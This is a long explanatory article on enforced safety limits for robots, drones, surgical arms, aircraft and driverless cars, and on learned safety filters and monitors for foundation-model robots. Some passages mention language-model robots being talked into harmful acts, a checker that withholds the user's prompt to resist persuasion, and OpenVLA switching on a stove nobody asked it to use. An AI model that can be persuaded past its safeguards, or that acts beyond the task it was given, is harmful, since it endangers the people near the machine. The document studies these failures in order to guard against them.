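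For example, a person might walk at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving towards them at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s and the arm stops in another 0.3 s. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m before the arm stops. The arm covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m during the reaction time and ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m while braking. Together they cover 0.89 m, before any allowance for reach or sensor error.

Almost three quarters of that distance comes from the person's walking, which the robot can't control, but the robot can stop sooner. At half the speed and with the same brakes, it stops in 0.15 s and the distance falls to 0.49 m. Every extra tenth of a second between a person's appearance and the start of braking adds 0.26 m.

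The 1.6 m/s figure comes from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place sensors around dangerous machines. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies the same walking speed to sensors that watch a three-dimensional zone. It adds that nobody can reach around, over or under such a zone if it fits the shape of the hazard properly. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives the 2024 edition's general formula as *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*, where *K* is the approach speed, *T* is the total time to stop, and the other two terms are supplements for reach and other factors. For a machine bolted to the floor, this formula is the part of the longer formula that covers the person's movement, plus the supplements.

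The allowances can make up most of the required distance. Under the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a laser scanner monitoring the floor needs an allowance of at least 0.85 m for a person's outstretched arm, because it detects legs and not hands. Adding that to the example gives 1.74 m at 1 m/s and 1.34 m at 0.5 m/s. Even a robot arm that is barely moving would need about a metre. This kind of cell suits a worker who walks past or brings parts now and then, but if the worker hands parts to the robot all day, designers usually use force limits instead.

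Cameras, scanners and a separate safety computer enforce the limits. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe them as external observer systems built into the cell, so the arm's own program doesn't need to detect people. To check the result, engineers following COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) trigger a stop and measure the gap between the robot and the object once the robot is still. They report results for each test because the gap may change with the size of the obstacle, the arm and the sensor. The market for fenceless systems is still growing. McLeod (2026), in *Machine Guarding*, covered Sensory Robotics, which offers sensor-based guarding for industrial robots.

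Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In most of them, a robot moving under its own power struck somebody, and many of the victims were doing maintenance on the robot. This suggests that the danger arises when somebody has a reason to be inside the boundary with the power on. The count can't show how well separation monitoring works, because most of that period predates ISO/TS 15066.

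Nearly all these arms follow fixed programs. In principle, an engineer could use a vision-language-action model to control one without changing the safety controller, provided the arm's stopping time remained valid for every movement the model commanded. Engineers would have less guidance outside the factory. ISO limits the 2016 specification to industrial robots, though it suggests that the principles may be useful elsewhere, and *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) found that key standards lag behind the technology.

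### Drones

A consumer drone's geofence is one of the simplest kinds of spatial limit. The drone compares its satellite position with an onboard map of restricted zones, such as those around airports. If a zone is enforced, the flight software won't start the motors inside it and stops the drone at the boundary when it approaches from outside. The geofence overrides a human pilot assisted by a conventional autopilot.

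DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, voluntarily began building no-fly zones into its drones' software in the early 2010s. After one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, the company issued a software update that barred flight within about 25 km of central Washington. Pilots with permission to fly in a zone could ask DJI to unlock it.

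In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing the zones in the United States. It replaced its own map with data from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned the former no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones". A pilot who enters one now gets an alert but can dismiss it and keep flying. The map still shows the boundary, but the drone no longer enforces it, so it is no longer a virtual cage.

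DJI reasoned that operators are responsible for their flights, and that the FAA had never required manufacturers to install geofences. American rules instead require most drones to broadcast their identity and position, which helps the authorities find a pilot afterwards. Another reason for the change was that the old zones didn't always match the official ones, and could ground police or fire service drones that were allowed to fly there. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. His point is strongest for careless pilots, who don't check a map before taking off and may dismiss a warning without reading it.

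The change's effect on safety is hard to determine. Four days before the announcement, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and tore a hole in its wing. The authorities had closed that airspace and DJI's enforced zones were still in operation, so the geofence plainly did not prevent every dangerous flight. Emergency closures are harder to enforce, though, because the new boundary has to reach the drone before it can stop a flight. The FAA receives more than a hundred reports a month of drones near airports, but a pilot who glimpses a drone can rarely identify its make, let alone its software version. A rise or fall in those reports would therefore be little evidence of how DJI's decision affected safety.

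The case shows that an enforced limit can disappear without any technical failure. The company that wrote the limit removed it with an update, for reasons of convenience and legal responsibility. A factory owner can't as easily remove a safety function that the cell's risk assessment depends on.

### Surgery

Louis Rosenberg developed "virtual fixtures" at a US Air Force laboratory in the early 1990s. He compared them to a ruler, which lets almost anybody draw a straight line quickly because it blocks movement in the wrong direction and leaves the pencil free to move along the edge. A virtual fixture does the same in software for a person steering a robot, even in places where nobody could put a real ruler, such as inside a patient.

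The computer splits the person's commanded velocity into a part along the preferred direction, *u*∥, and a part across it, *u*⊥. It then sends the robot

*v* = *u*∥ + *cu*⊥

where *c* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a surgeon moves a tool at 10 mm/s along a planned line and drifts across it at 4 mm/s. With *c* = 0.25, the drift falls to 1 mm/s. With *c* = 0, the tool cannot leave the line at all. Engineers call the fixture soft in the former case and hard in the latter. A forbidden-region fixture applies the rule only at the edge of a protected zone and only to motion into it, so the tool moves freely everywhere else.

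Stryker's Mako system uses such boundaries in hip and knee replacements. Before the operation, the surgical team plans the cuts on a CT scan of the patient's joint. During surgery, a camera tracks markers fixed to the bones while the surgeon guides a cutting tool mounted on a robotic arm. When the tool reaches the planned surface, the arm pushes back. The surgeon acts as the controller inside this cage, and no part of the boundary has to be learned.

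In 2016, Bell and colleagues reported a randomised trial in Glasgow that compared Mako with conventional surgery for partial knee replacement. The slope of the shinbone component came within 2 degrees of the plan in 80% of the robotic operations and 22% of the conventional ones. For the side-to-side angle of the thighbone component, the figures were 70% and 28%. The two groups received different implants, so the boundary may not account for the whole difference.

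Patients seem to have gained less than the angles suggest. After two years, the two groups' overall scores for pain and function did not differ significantly. The boundary kept the cut where the plan specified, as designed, but accurate cutting does not show whether the plan was medically the best one for that knee.

The knee also suits this method unusually well. The surgeon clamps or braces the leg, the bone keeps its shape, and the markers move with the bone. In soft tissue, the protected surface would deform whenever the tool touched it, so the computer would have to keep redrawing the boundary.

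### Aircraft

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is the best-known safety filter in service. The US Air Force began fitting it to the fighter in 2014, after decades of development with NASA and Lockheed Martin. It overrides the pilot only to prevent the aircraft from flying into the ground.

The computer tracks the aircraft's position and stores a digital map of the terrain. It continually predicts the escape path the aircraft would follow if the computer took over now, rolled the wings level and pulled up at about 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues give this fixed manoeuvre as an example of a simple baseline. The pilot keeps control as long as the escape path clears the terrain by a margin. If the path is about to touch that margin and the pilot has not acted, the system flies the manoeuvre and then hands control back.

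A rough calculation shows why a minimum height would be a poor substitute. An aircraft that dives at angle *γ* and speed *v*, and pulls up with a net acceleration *a*, loses a height of about

(*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos *γ*)

before it is level. At 250 m/s and a net 4 g, or 39 m/s², that is about 24 m from a 10-degree dive and 470 m from a 45-degree dive. If the aircraft first spends a second rolling upright in the steeper dive, it loses roughly another 180 m. At 300 m above the ground, then, a pilot in the shallow dive is in the safe set and a pilot in the steep one is already outside it. A fixed floor high enough for the steep dive would forbid the low flying that fighter pilots train for.

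The designers ranked their aims with this in mind. The system must first do no harm, then must not impede the pilot, and only then must avoid collisions. Not impeding the pilot ranks above avoiding collisions because pilots switch off equipment that interrupts them, and a filter can't prevent a collision when it is off. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to intervene.

By the mid-2020s Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. That count depends on judging what would have happened without the system, and it leaves out cases where the system failed to act. There is little doubt about one 2016 case that the Air Force made public, in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and the jet went into a steep dive at more than 600 knots. The system pulled it out some 4,000 feet above sea level, while his instructor was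 shouting at him over the radio to recover.

The X-62A is closer to the robots in the earlier sections because its controller was learned. It is an F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt so that its computers can imitate other aircraft or run experimental piloting software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it for 21 test flights of machine-learning agents. The series ended with mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of about 1,200 miles an hour.

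The agents flew with several safeguards. The test team required them to follow human pilots' training rules, including minimum distances from the other aircraft and the ground. Those rules mattered because the winning agent in DARPA's simulated contests of 2020 had relied on head-on gun attacks, which pilots may not practise against each other. The X-62A's own computers also monitor the aircraft and, if it exceeds set limits, disconnect the experimental controller and return control to a safety pilot. The safety pilots on board could also take over at any time.

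DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to intervene during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the flights. We also can't tell from this how much of the credit belongs to the agents and how much to the limits around them. The arrangement is a Simplex one with two trained people as the baseline controller, and few owners of a warehouse robot could afford to employ two people for this.

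### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi's service area is part of its operating domain, the conditions in which it may run. The routing software won't plan a trip outside the mapped area, and the operator can suspend the service when a storm arrives. Unlike a barrier filter, which acts within fractions of a second, these limits take effect long before any particular crash is possible. They work mostly by keeping the car away from situations that its controller handles badly.

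Regulators can write the domain into a permit. In June 2022, California first let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The permit covered certain streets between 10 pm and 6 am, at no more than 30 miles an hour, and excluded heavy rain, fog and smoke. A computer can check the time, speed and position exactly, but deciding whether fog is "heavy" takes some judgement, whether by a sensor or by a person in an operations centre.

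Driverless-car operators have widened their domains as they gained experience. At the end of 2025 Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, was carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It had begun to use freeways in some of these areas and had announced many more cities for 2026. Its cars rely heavily on learned models to recognise their surroundings and predict what other road users will do. This makes them the largest public example of learned control inside an enforced boundary, although the boundary governs only where they drive.

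Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and estimated 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The company has an interest in the result, but it published its method and the difference is large. Because the human drivers were in the same places, an easy choice of streets can't explain all of the difference. For the same reason, the result is mainly evidence about the driving and only indirectly about the boundary. No comparable figure exists for the same cars allowed on every road in the country, and no operator is likely to produce one.

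Restricting driverless cars to a mapped area does not prevent dangerous behaviour inside it. In late 2025 the school district in Austin complained that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times, and the company recalled its software to correct the behaviour. The streets were all in the permitted area, and the cars' position and speed may have been normal. Passing was dangerous because a stopped school bus with its lights flashing means that children may be crossing the road. An operator could keep its cars off those streets at school hours, but it would then have no service there at those times.

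### A movement space in European law

Most of the limits so far came from manufacturers and standards bodies. One of them becomes a legal duty for many machines sold in Europe on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts the treatment of robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" among the regulation's central features.

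The clause, in Annex III, section 1.2.1, covers the control systems of machines whose behaviour or logic is wholly or partly "self-evolving" and which can work with varying degrees of autonomy. These systems must not cause the machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to maintain its inherent safety. Where software performs a safety function, the control system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep it for a year after collection.

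A movement space is easy to turn into a virtual cage because an engineer can enter it in a safety controller as joint ranges and planes. A defined task is harder. "Move boxes from this conveyor to that pallet" has fairly clear limits, but "tidy the workshop" does not, and a robot can stay within its movement space while doing something nobody asked for. The clause also requires a result but not a separate mechanism for achieving it, so a manufacturer could try to argue that a well-trained controller never leaves its space. But the same section also requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, and a manufacturer can show this much more easily with an independent monitor than with test results from a network.

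Another rule in the section protects the boundary from the machine's learning. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. In safety-filter terms, the safe set stays as the manufacturer defined it while the controller keeps learning.

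The European Union also treats a learned monitor more strictly than a conventional one. An outside body must approve safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Manufacturers of ordinary logic units for safety functions, and of devices that detect people, can assess their own products if they follow the recognised standards in full. A company that wants to sell quickly therefore has a reason to keep machine learning out of the monitor, even if the controller uses it.

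Many of the deaths in Layne's count occurred during maintenance, which has its own provision. If a machine has to run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled, the mode selector must disable all other modes and allow dangerous functions only while somebody holds a control and only in conditions of reduced risk. There is a further condition on the machine's sensors. If the machine can't meet all these conditions, the selector must activate some other protection for the person working there.

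It isn't clear which robots the clause covers. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the Regulation never explicitly defines "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms, and that the term may cover much more than many technologists would assume. An engineer might take it to mean a robot that goes on training after delivery. That narrow reading would exclude most vision-language-action models, because their weights stay fixed until the developer sends an update, yet these controllers prompted much of the present worry. On a broad reading, the clause would cover any machine whose behaviour came from training. The Regulation more clearly excludes cars, aircraft, machinery built for the military, research machines in temporary laboratory use and many household appliances, though courts will presumably have to decide whether a domestic humanoid is a household appliance.

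The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, kept the clause's wording but removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. According to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), negotiators agreed in June 2026 on another amendment, which covers digital paperwork and common specifications.

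Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the July change deeply concerning, because AI now performs safety functions that mechanical guards used to perform, and a failure can kill. The worry is reasonable, but whether it proves right depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write. The amendment obliges the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, whose rules for AI in such products now start on the same date in 2028. For about eighteen months before then, the movement-space clause will apply without the additional AI requirements, and manufacturers will have to decide what a learned robot's "defined task" is.

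## The case for limits that take account of context

Limits on a robot's location and speed can't by themselves keep it to the "defined task" in the Machinery Regulation. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots run by foundation models need several layers of safeguards that take account of the situation. Foundation models, which include vision-language-action models, are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

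In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Alexander Robey explains that shutting a robot down at a predefined limit was often enough, because engineers could anticipate most risks. An arm that welds the same seam all day faces the same few hazards, which can be listed before it starts work. But a robot that takes spoken instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen faces new combinations of objects, people and requests. George Pappas, the paper's senior author, contrasts robots with chatbots, which can generally refuse harmful requests. A robot has to recognise when something in the room makes a reasonable request dangerous, such as when a person's hand is where the mug should be.

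They propose three defences. Developers would write clearer rules for the model, sometimes called an AI constitution, and include them in its standing instructions. They would add safety checks at several stages between the request and the robot's movement, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole robot. They would also train the model on data about which actions are safe in which circumstances.

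Of these, only the checkpoints can act as a virtual cage. A constitution works only so far as the model follows it, as with the prompts in Google DeepMind's AutoRT trial, and researchers have already talked robots run by language models into harmful acts. Safety training can reduce the number of dangerous commands but can't block those that still occur. The cage's effectiveness therefore depends largely on how well the checkpoints can judge a situation.

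### Two gates

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a design for such checkpoints in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They divide robot safety into three kinds. Action safety covers physical limits such as avoiding collisions, staying within joint ranges and controlling force. Decision safety is about whether an action makes sense given the objects and people involved. A robot that puts a soft toy on a hot stove violates decision safety even if it moves slowly, hits nothing and sets the toy down gently. Human-centred safety is about whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. It is the hardest of the three to enforce, since Kim and colleagues describe perceived safety as subjective and changeable.

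Advocates of context-aware limits argue that every existing safeguard leaves a gap. Training a model to behave well improves its usual behaviour, but when it misjudges something new, nothing checks its command before it reaches the motors. A physical filter can prevent a collision but can't infer that handing somebody a knife is dangerous, because it processes only shapes and speeds. A language model that reviews plans may recognise that danger, but it reacts too slowly to prevent a collision and may hallucinate. Software that infers what people want can make a robot more considerate. It can't set a hard limit, though, because people's intentions are ambiguous and their preferences change.

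Their design therefore has two gates. Monitors track the robot's perception, planning and control, and send risk estimates to both gates. The decision gate reviews each plan before the robot commits to it, and can reject the plan, request another or check with the user. The action gate checks the motor commands while the robot moves, and changes any that would break a physical limit. If a robot planned to hand someone a knife blade-first, the decision gate should reject the plan. If the robot then lurched while offering the handle, the action gate would have to slow or stop the arm.

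The gates can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan to a counter when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the decision gate reject the plan, and the robot would stop, still holding the pan. In their design, the monitors instead represent the danger as a zone that moves with the child. The robot slows down, stays 1.0 m away rather than the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision, and takes the pan somewhere farther from the child. The decision gate lets it continue as long as the action gate can maintain that distance.

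This is a scenario, not an experiment, and it assumes that the robot recognises in time that the pan is hot and that the person is a child. "Necessary" is also a strong word for what the paper establishes, since a robot that only moves sealed boxes between two shelves may need only physical limits. The argument is more convincing for homes and hospitals, where nobody can list the tasks and hazards in advance.

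Kim and colleagues still keep a virtual cage. Their action gate is the last safeguard, and every command must pass through it to reach the motors. Fazl Barez, who co-wrote the *Science Robotics* paper, takes a similar position. In *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), he writes that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time, but he also asks for a physical emergency brake and for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Advocates of fixed boundaries want such limits too, so the dispute is about whether the limits are sufficient.

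### Turning a hazard into a forbidden zone

A decision gate can reject a plan to carry water across a desk with a laptop on it, but a better system would let the robot carry the water around the laptop. To do that, the system has to represent the hazard as a region of space to avoid. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that does this for a robot arm.

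The system first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 camera images with depth readings, and labels the objects in it. It then queries a language model, GPT-4o, about each object. If the arm is holding a cup of water, for example, the queries cover whether it is unsafe for the cup to be above, under or around a laptop. The system repeats each query several times and takes the majority answer. Other queries cover whether the arm should move more cautiously near the object and whether it may tilt what it is holding.

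If the answer is that water must not be above the laptop, the program fits a smooth shape around the laptop's position on the map and stretches it upwards, beyond the arm's reach. A barrier function then keeps the gripper out of this column of air, just as it would keep a robot away from a wall. In the simplest case the shape is an ellipsoid, and the function is

*h* = (*x*/*a*)² + (*y*/*b*)² + (*z*/*c*)² − 1

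where *x*, *y* and *z* give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the shape, and *a*, *b* and *c* are half its width, depth and height.

Suppose *a* is 0.2 m and the gripper is level with the middle of the column, 0.3 m to the side of its centre. Then *h* = 1.5² − 1 = 1.25. In one demonstration, the filter let *h* fall no faster than *h*² per second, which here would limit the gripper's approach to about 10 cm/s. With extra caution, the limit was a quarter of that, or 2.6 cm/s here. If the arm is holding a dry sponge, the language model should list no hazard, and the arm may pass straight over the laptop.

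Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that a person steered remotely, with 40 runs for each method. An ordinary filter that only prevented collisions let the arm break the context-dependent rules up to 65% of the time, depending on the scene and the object it held. With the new filter, the arm didn't break them in any scene. The new filter also didn't slow operators down in a separate bottle-moving task, where they completed 132 transfers an hour with it and 120 without it. It also worked with learned controllers in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

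The zero is less impressive than it looks, because it counts only breaches of rules that the system itself had generated. If the language model had missed a hazard, carrying water over it would not have counted as a violation. Brunke and colleagues separately tested how well the model named hazards, using a set of more than 50 correct rules. The model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct, so it was much more likely to invent a hazard than to miss one. Inventing hazards is the better mistake, though it makes the robot take some detours. They had also adjusted the prompt until the model did well enough on their validation data, so it may do worse on unfamiliar objects. The test scenes also contained nothing that moved on its own.

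Others have used the same method. Gu, Cheng and Gao (2026) applied it to a two-armed robot in *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models*. A project at Carnegie Mellon University plans to write the rules in a small formal language, so that "Do not move the glass over the laptop" becomes `avoid(above(glass, laptop))`.

A mobile robot can't map every room before it enters. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CORE that works out the rules as the robot moves. A vision-language model examines the camera image and writes rules using four relations: on, near, around and between. For example, the rules might allow the robot to drive on the floor, but not around a wet-floor sign or between two traffic cones. Other software finds those areas in the image and projects them onto a map of 20 cm squares.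 CORE counts how often each square has appeared safe or unsafe, and the robot may enter a square if at least half the sightings were safe. A barrier function then keeps the robot inside the permitted squares.

Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the controller steered the robot towards somewhere it shouldn't go. CORE prevented this in 28 of 30 trials. A version that used rules written before the robot set out prevented it in 5, and a filter that only avoided obstacles never did. On a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE stopped 13 of 15 unsafe trips and allowed 13 of 15 safe ones. The obstacle filter stopped none of the unsafe trips, but this was almost inevitable, because the researchers had chosen hazards that weren't physical obstacles. The trials show that a robot can detect such hazards with some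 success, but they don't measure how often such hazards occur.

### Learning which situations lead to failure

Some hazards are hard to describe as a zone. Whether an open bag of sweets spills depends on where the gripper holds it, how the plastic folds and how the contents shift. A latent safety filter learns from recordings which situations lead to such failures. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested this method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, where its results could be compared with an exact solution. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues improved the method in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (November 2025).

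The filter begins with a world model, a network that compresses the camera images and the arm's position into several hundred numbers, called the latent state *z*. The world model also predicts how *z* will change if the arm takes a given action. People then mark the recorded images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. A second network learns from these labels to compute a score *ℓ*(*z*), which is positive when the scene looks safe and negative when it looks like a failure.

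A scene can look safe just before a spill, so the filter also needs to look ahead. A third network estimates

*V*(*z*) = min{ *ℓ*(*z*), max *V*(*z*′) }

where *z*′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all the actions the arm could take. *V* is the worst score the arm will reach from now on if it does its best to avoid failure. A full bag that is certain to tip over has a positive *ℓ* but a negative *V*. It is in the same position as a robot that hasn't yet reached the wall but can no longer brake in time. The calculation is a form of reachability analysis, with the world model's predictions in place of equations of motion.

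Earlier latent filters worked like a Simplex switch, with a learned fallback that took over when *V* fell too low. This prevented spills, but the fallback often kept the arm from lifting the bag. Nakamura and colleagues wanted the smaller corrections that a barrier function makes. Their filter, LatentCBF, generates many possible actions, discards those that would reduce *V* too quickly, and picks the remaining action closest to the one the controller proposed. One of their settings allows *V* to fall by up to about 15% in a single step. The filter can compare 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to use while the arm is moving.

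Nakamura and colleagues had to solve two problems to make this work. People had labelled each image only as safe or failed, so the learned score jumped from one to the other at the last moment and gave the filter little warning. A penalty during training made the score change gradually, without extra labels. The network that estimates *V* had also been trained mainly on the fallback's cautious actions, so its estimates for ordinary grasping and lifting were poor. So the team drew half of its training runs from a controller attempting the task.

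In the main experiment, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The researchers had trained its controller on both good and bad demonstrations, so that it would sometimes spill the candy. They ran 20 trials with each filter from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
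| Barrier without the smoothing penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Where the unfiltered arm would have spilled the sweets, the switching filter always made it stall, while LatentCBF usually let it lift the bag successfully. LatentCBF's success depended on the starting position. From one position, the unfiltered arm spilled the sweets in every trial, and with LatentCBF it always lifted the bag safely. From another, the unfiltered arm spilled in 85% of trials. LatentCBF prevented these spills, but the arm stalled in 60% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into situations the controller had not trained on.

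The absence of spills is encouraging, but the sample is small. From the third position, the unfiltered arm never spilled anything, so only 40 of LatentCBF's trials tested whether it could prevent spills. A filter that failed one time in twenty would still complete 40 trials without a spill about 13% of the time. The experiment also covered only one kind of failure, which the researchers had chosen and labelled beforehand.

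*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tries to remove that restriction by letting people state the filter's constraint in ordinary language. Its method includes prompting a model to judge whether a series of images from the robot's cameras shows the robot breaking the stated rule. This combines the two approaches and would spare people from labelling thousands of images for every new hazard, but a learned model may then have to determine what counts as a failure.

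### A checker that does not see the request

If a safeguard understands language, the person giving the robot instructions may be able to persuade it. In *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*, Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) suggest not passing the user's words to it. Their design, developed at Princeton University, is named after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey built-in laws.

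The robot's language model turns the request into a sequence of commands, as usual. The commands then travel over a one-way link to a separate checker, which can block or amend them before they reach the motors. The checker applies only the rules and never receives the user's prompt, so the user can't argue with it. The layout comes from nuclear inspection equipment, in which the host and the inspectors each supply part of the machine.

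The checker may not be able to tell from the commands whether a plan is safe. The Princeton team's example is a request to put a metal cube in a shipping container. If the checker is confident that the plan is safe, the robot carries it out. If the checker is uncertain, it selects a physical test for the robot to perform and report on. If the plan is unsafe or the checker can't verify it, the checker drops it without telling the user. The team demonstrated this with a Spot robot, a Geiger counter, a scale, and cubes of aluminium and uranium. Uranium is about seven times as dense as aluminium, so weighing can distinguish cubes of the same size that look alike. To save time, the checker requests a test only when the result could change its decision enough to make the test worthwhile.

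The Asimov Box is an early concept that Glaser and colleagues presented in slides in April 2026, with a prototype but no figures for how often it works. It is meant mainly to stop people from deliberately misusing a robot, and hiding the prompt from the checker could make it worse at preventing accidents. If a user mentions that an unlabelled bottle contains bleach, for example, the checker won't receive that information and will need to get it some other way.

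### When a learned model draws the boundary

Engineers who favour fixed boundaries can reply that these systems give up the proof that made a boundary trustworthy, one that didn't depend on any neural network. When a learned model draws the zone, the proof guarantees only that the robot will stay out of the area the model marked. If the model misses the laptop, the robot can carry water over it without breaking any rule.

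CORE's results support this. All of its failures came from steps before the barrier function, when the vision-language model chose the wrong rule or the software put the hazard in the wrong place. On a separate set of 100 images, the model identified unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time and took about four seconds on average to answer. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would cover two metres in that time, and in some simulated runs the model recognised the hazard too late. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that, even with such errors, 90% of trips are guaranteed to be safe, provided their estimate of the model's accuracy is right. One unsafe trip in ten would be unacceptable for a factory safety controller.

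Latent filters have a similar weakness. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee because parts of it are learned. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), errors in the world model can carry over into the safety value, so the filter may assign high confidence to a future that won't happen. It proposes making the filter more cautious when recent predictions have been wrong. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead builds possible disturbances into the predictions. However, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) warns that a filter calibrated to accept very few failures may also block safe actions.

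A learned safeguard may also share the controller's blind spots. Kim and colleagues want the two to have separate parameters and training objectives, and as little training data in common as possible. They concede that this is hard to ensure when both rely on foundation models, because even models from different companies may have learned from the same data. If a particular kind of pressure cooker is missing from the training data of both, both may treat it as an ordinary pot.

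These are good reasons not to call such systems guaranteed, but they don't show that a fixed boundary would do better. The obstacle filter in the CORE trials had a sound proof but prevented none of the unsafe trips. An unreliable limit on carrying water over laptops is still useful if the alternative is no limit, as long as it doesn't weaken the limits that engineers can prove.

The harm a model's mistake can do depends on how the designer combines its judgements with fixed limits. In CORE, the vision-language model decides where the robot may drive as well as where it may not, so a mistake can allow the robot into a dangerous area. The filter built by Brunke and colleagues is safer in this respect, because it adds the language model's rules to separate limits on collisions and joint movement. A robot arm may take a detour or get stuck if the model invents a hazard. If the model misses a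 real one, the arm may spill water on a laptop, but the limits that keep it from hitting the desk still apply.

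## The case for safety in the controller and the body

Even layered limits don't prevent harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid. *OGAM* (2026) tested OpenVLA on 87 instructions unlike those in its usual tests. In about half the episodes, it carried out or attempted a task from its training instead, and 13 episodes produced a hazard that nobody had asked for. Told to "put the rack in the stove", it switched the stove on and left it unattended. OpenVLA is an old model by now, but the stove is a good example of a harm that speed and workspace limits would not prevent, because the arm could switch it on slowly and without leaving its workspace.

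Some researchers want to train the controller itself to avoid harm. Some robot makers rely more on the body, which they make too light and soft to hurt anyone badly.

### Training with a budget for harm

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a vision-language-action model under a budget. The designer gives the controller a reward *r* for progress and a cost *c* for each unsafe event, and training looks for the controller that will

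maximise E[Σ *γᵗrₜ*] subject to E[Σ *γᵗcₜ*] ≤ *b*

where E is the average over many runs, *t* counts the steps in a run, *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and *b* is the budget.

The training program subtracts *λ* times the cost from the reward. It raises *λ* while the average cost is over budget, so that unsafe events lower the score more, and reduces *λ* once the cost is under budget. The designer chooses the budget and the program finds the penalty, whereas Pham and colleagues had to guess the size of their collision penalty. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed penalties, and none that kept within the budget matched the success rate of the adjustable one.

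The robot worked in simulated homes, where it had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. It incurred a cost for events such as colliding repeatedly in a tight corner, hitting something it had seen earlier but could no longer see, knocking over fragile things near its target, or touching a lit stove. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that a comparison model settled at when trained only to succeed.

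| Task | Success: comparison model | Success: SafeVLA | Cost per run: comparison model | Cost per run: SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the total cost fell by 84% and success rose slightly. The comparison model's higher-cost runs were also more likely to fail, so avoiding collisions may have helped the robot complete the tasks. The difference in cost was largest on tasks that the robot could hardly ever complete. The comparison model kept bumping into things and had an average cost of 71.7, while the safety-trained model tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop, with an average cost of 2.2.

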